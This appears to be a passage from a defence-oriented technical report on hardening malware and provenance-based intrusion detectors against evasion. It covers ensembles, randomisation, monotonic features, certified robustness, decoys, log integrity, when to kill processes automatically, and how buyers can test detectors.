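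MirGuard's margin over the other detectors is uncertain, because some of their scores are arithmetically impossible. The paper reports a precision of 0.334 for MAGIC under the edge attack, which would limit its F-score to 0.50 even if it caught every malicious node, but the reported F-score is 0.533. The labels mark 12,846 nodes in the recording as malicious, whereas Yan and colleagues counted 72 when they tested ProvAgent on it. The longer list presumably includes many ordinary nodes near the attack, so a high score is weak evidence that MirGuard finds the few nodes that matter.

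MirGuard offers no formal guarantee. Sang and colleagues assumed that the audit records were intact, and their simulated edits resembled the alterations used in training. No attacker studied MirGuard and designed an attack against it.

### Detectors that miss the same attacks

An ensemble, which combines several detectors, helps only if the detectors miss different attacks. If two detectors each miss 20% of attacks, the share that both miss is 20% multiplied by the chance that the second misses an attack the first missed.

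| Chance that the second detector misses what the first missed | Attacks missed by both |
|---|---|
| 20% (independent misses) | 4% |
| 80% | 16% |
| 100% | 20% |

If each detector also flags 0.1% of a million harmless processes, raising an alarm when either one flags a process produces up to 2,000 false alarms instead of 1,000, for a gain of four percentage points in the middle row.

Different detectors can miss many of the same malicious programs. In the Navy prize challenge, 23% of the never-seen malicious programs got past all eight detectors, compared with the about 2% expected if the detectors' misses had been independent.

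A better ensemble combines detectors that work differently. Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) say in *MARLIN* that graph detectors that learn normal activity spot new variations of an attack but are vulnerable to padding, while rule-based detectors that follow long chains of events resist padding but can miss variations. Their system, MARLIN, compares activity with flexible patterns of known attack techniques. It found all 31 attacks in its main test, with one false positive, and all three attacks in a small evasion test. Someone still has to supply the patterns, so it would be useful to pair MARLIN with a learned detector.

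ProvFusion's seven votes are not fully independent, because they all combine the same three scores from one graph. Yang and colleagues tested it against mimicry by adding only 1,000 to 5,000 edges, fewer than Goyal and colleagues had needed to evade older detectors. An ensemble is also not guaranteed to stop an attacker who has copies of all its detectors and can search for an attack that evades every one.

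### Randomised detectors

Randomisation makes a detector harder to copy. Khasawneh and colleagues first showed how easily an attacker could copy a fixed detector. Their copy of a simple detector agreed with the original over 99% of the time. Inserting randomly chosen instructions into malware did not help it evade detection, but inserting one well-chosen instruction before each branch then hid most malware and slowed it by only about 10%.

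RHMD switches unpredictably among up to six detectors that use different measurements or time intervals. An attacker's surrogate model can't match all of them at once, and its minimum error depends on how often they disagree. In tests, malware built to evade the surrogate no longer escaped detection. RHMD's accuracy is the average of its detectors' accuracies, so it is less accurate than the best of them used alone. A version with three detectors added less than 2% to the processor's area and power use.

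Switching between detectors can be more effective when the system checks each program repeatedly. If the system picks one of three detectors at random for each of ten checks, malware that evades only one of the detectors has a 1 in 59,049 chance of passing every check. Malware that evades all three will still pass, and a harmless program that one of the three wrongly flags has a 98% chance of causing at least one false alarm.

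In *Stochastic-HMDs*, Islam, Alouani and Khasawneh proposed running a detector at a slightly reduced voltage, which causes random errors in its multiplications. The method caught over 94% of evasive malware and reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points. The attacker in this test could not see inside the model, and the team simulated the errors in software when it measured detection. The defence also needs protected voltage controls, because an intruder who could change the voltage could disable the defence.

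### Features that are hard to change

An attacker can easily add harmless activity to a program but may be unable to remove the activity that does the harm. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) based a guarantee on this in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*. A detector is monotonic if its score never falls when a feature rises. If the attacker's changes cannot lower any feature, a monotonic detector that flags a program will also flag every version of it the attacker can produce.

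An attacker who can only add activity cannot lower the count of overwritten files, but can lower the share of events that overwrite files by adding harmless events. But counts keep rising while a process runs, so a busy server may eventually cross any threshold. Counting within fixed periods avoids this, but lets an attacker spread the harm over several periods.

Gimenez and colleagues compared a standard set of thousands of features of Windows program files with 40 chosen for being hard to change. Their other detector, ERDALT, learns which combinations of features an attacker cannot lower. For example, if an attacker can replace one system request with an equivalent, the combined count of the two stays the same.

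| Detector | AUC | Malware that resisted every attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, standard features | 0.962 | 81.0% |
| Random forest, 40 chosen features | 0.946 | 98.5% |
| Monotonic boosted trees, 40 chosen features | 0.762 | 100% |
| ERDALT, standard features | 0.930 | 96.0% |

The strict guarantee made the detector much less accurate. The random forest with the chosen features has no guarantee, but it looks like the best compromise. The 40 features are hard to change only for someone without the malware's source code, so the guarantee does not cover a state that writes its own malware.

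### Certified robustness

Researchers became interested in formal guarantees partly because so many defences had failed. Attackers defeated six of nine defences accepted for a 2018 conference months before it took place, according to *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023). The method in that paper certifies that no attack can change the detector's verdict on a particular input by inserting, deleting or replacing up to a stated number of elements. The certificate holds even if the attacker knows everything about the model and has unlimited computing power.

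The detector makes many copies of the input, deletes elements at random from each, classifies each copy, and takes a vote. An edit can affect a copy's vote only if the deletion leaves some of the edit in place. If each element has a 99.5% chance of deletion, the chance that all 128 changed elements are deleted is 0.995¹²⁸, or about 53%. If the detector classified every copy of the original as malicious, it would therefore still classify more than half of the altered copies as malicious.

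In general, with a simple majority vote, the number of edits covered is

log(1.5 − μ) / log(d)

rounded down, where μ is the share of votes for the verdict and d is the chance of deletion. With μ at 99% and d at 99.5%, this gives 134. Since the detector can sample only some of the possible copies, it uses a cautious estimate of μ, and the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

Huang and colleagues tested this on program files. With 99.5% deletion, accuracy fell from 98.9% to 96.5%, and the verdict was both correct and certified against 128 edits for 91% of files. On another dataset, 99% deletion lowered accuracy to 86.9%. Each certificate took about 1,000 runs of the model, so certifying a million processes a day would take about a billion runs.

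The deletion method suits long files better than short traces. Deleting 99.5% of a 1,000-call trace would leave about five calls. Deleting 90% would leave about 100, but the certificate could then cover at most six edits, and mimicry attacks on provenance graphs have added thousands of events. *AdaptDel* (2025) varies the deletion rate with the input, which may help with traces of different lengths.

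In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) certify against limited changes to 2,381 features of a file, using votes from 50 altered copies. One edit to a program may change many features at once, so a buyer can't translate that limit directly into a number of edits. A certificate can also understate a detector's robustness. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), measured robustness was up to 30 points above certified accuracy, though the two measures are not strictly comparable.

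### Protection outside the model

Defenders can make a detector harder to study by limiting who can query it and what it returns. In Li, Akil and Bertino's tests, MalGuise took up to 240 search steps per program, guided by the detector's confidence score. Hiding the score and limiting queries would make such a search much harder. Neither measure affects an attacker who has bought a copy of the detector, so a military buyer could ask the vendor to train a separate model for its network. This would cost more, and few others would have tested the model.

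An allow-list permits only approved programs to start. Unless an intruder bypasses the list, it blocks new malicious programs, including those a detector would miss. It does not stop an intruder who uses approved administration tools or takes over an approved process. It works best on a machine with a fixed purpose, such as a weapon's control computer. On a developer's laptop, staff would have to approve new programs constantly, and a delayed approval could hold up an urgent security fix.

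Decoys are files, accounts or machines that no legitimate process has a reason to use. Harmless processes rarely access them, so decoys largely avoid the base-rate problem. Suppose a network runs a million processes a day, ten of them malicious, and three malicious and two harmless processes access decoys. Three-fifths of the alarms are then real, compared with one in 1,050 for the detector in the earlier example. Backup and search programs read almost everything, so defenders have to exempt them from the alarms, and an intruder may then hide inside one. An intruder who already knows which document to steal may never access a decoy.

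All these detectors need trustworthy records, because even a detector that works correctly can produce wrong results from false ones. Heinzl and Nissl distinguish mimicry, which leaves the records accurate, from attacks that delete, falsify or back-date them. Sensors can number their records and send them to another machine at once, so that defenders can detect gaps and later changes. Defenders can also trigger a harmless test event at random times and check that its record arrives. But an intruder who controls the kernel may be able to falsify a record before the sensor sends it. Moving the detector into hardware doesn't remove the problem, because hardware detectors can also suffer faults. *Silent Blindness* (2026) was the first study to analyse such faults in detectors based on performance counters.

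Network records provide an independent check on a computer's own logs. If a laptop's log shows no connections but a network sensor recorded it sending two gigabytes abroad, the log is incomplete or someone has tampered with it. Encryption hides the contents of the traffic but usually not its volume, timing or destination. Comparing the two records requires having them in one place, with synchronised clocks. MeriTalk reported that DISA was combining security and operational data from separate parts of the agency in 2026, and that Hermann expected to finish by the end of the year. Network records do not help against an intruder who alters data on one machine and sends nothing.

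### When to act without a person

Killing a process makes sense only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm. Let B be the damage prevented by killing a malicious process, C the damage caused by killing a harmless one, and p the chance that the process is malicious. Killing is worthwhile if pB > (1 − p)C, which means

p > C / (B + C)

The values below are invented.

| Action | B | C | Required chance of malice |
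|---|---|---|---|
| Kill a process on an office laptop | 50 | 5 | 9% |
| Kill a navigation process on a ship under way | 50 | 950 | 95% |
| Block the navigation computer's new outside connections | 30 | 10 | 25% |

In the earlier alarm-budget example, only 28% of alarms were real even at the strictest threshold. Alarms this unreliable would justify blocking new connections from the navigation computer but not killing the navigation process. The model that killed 18% of harmless processes in the Cardiff and Airbus tests would be unacceptable on that computer.

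Human review is too slow to stop fast ransomware, and a ship out of contact may have no analyst. An overworked reviewer may approve every proposed action, so that review adds little but delay. A sensible compromise is to let software take quick, reversible steps, such as blocking connections or saving a copy of memory, and to require a person's approval before it stops a mission process. Commanders can also list in advance the processes that software must never kill. This list needs protection, because an intruder who read it would know which processes to hide in.

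### Testing before purchase

Hermann's concern about accrediting automatic decisions is partly about evidence. A vendor's accuracy figure on old files is not enough, so the buyer should test the detector on attacks that appeared after the vendor finished training it. Li, Akil and Bertino provide a useful example. They trained a detector on malware from March to May 2024, left out June, then updated the detector each month and tested it on the next month's malware. Between 27% and 50% of each month's malware families had not appeared in the preceding month's data. However, their harmless files had no dates, so the test could not show how new legitimate software affects false alarms.

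The buyer can measure false alarms by running the detector on its own endpoints for several weeks with automatic responses switched off. The trial should include exercises, software updates, periods of heavy load and mission software, using replicas for the mission software if the real machines are too important to risk. The buyer should also count lost records.

Buyers should compare vendors' detectors at the same false positive rate, chosen to fit the number of alarms their analysts can handle. Li, Akil and Bertino used rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%, but even 0.5% would mean 5,000 false alarms among a million harmless processes. To show with 95% confidence that a detector's rate is below 0.01%, a buyer needs about 30,000 independent trials on harmless processes without a false alarm, because zero false alarms in n trials puts the true rate below about 3/n. By the same rule, a detector that catches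 all of 50 independent attacks could still miss up to about 6% of similar ones.

A red team that adapts to the detector should report how many attempts and how many days each successful evasion took, since a defence that increases the time needed from an hour to a month is valuable even if it eventually fails. The team should also try to disable the sensor, poison the retraining data and make the detector kill an important process. The contract should let the buyer repeat the main tests after each significant update, because a retrained model can lose protection that an earlier version had.
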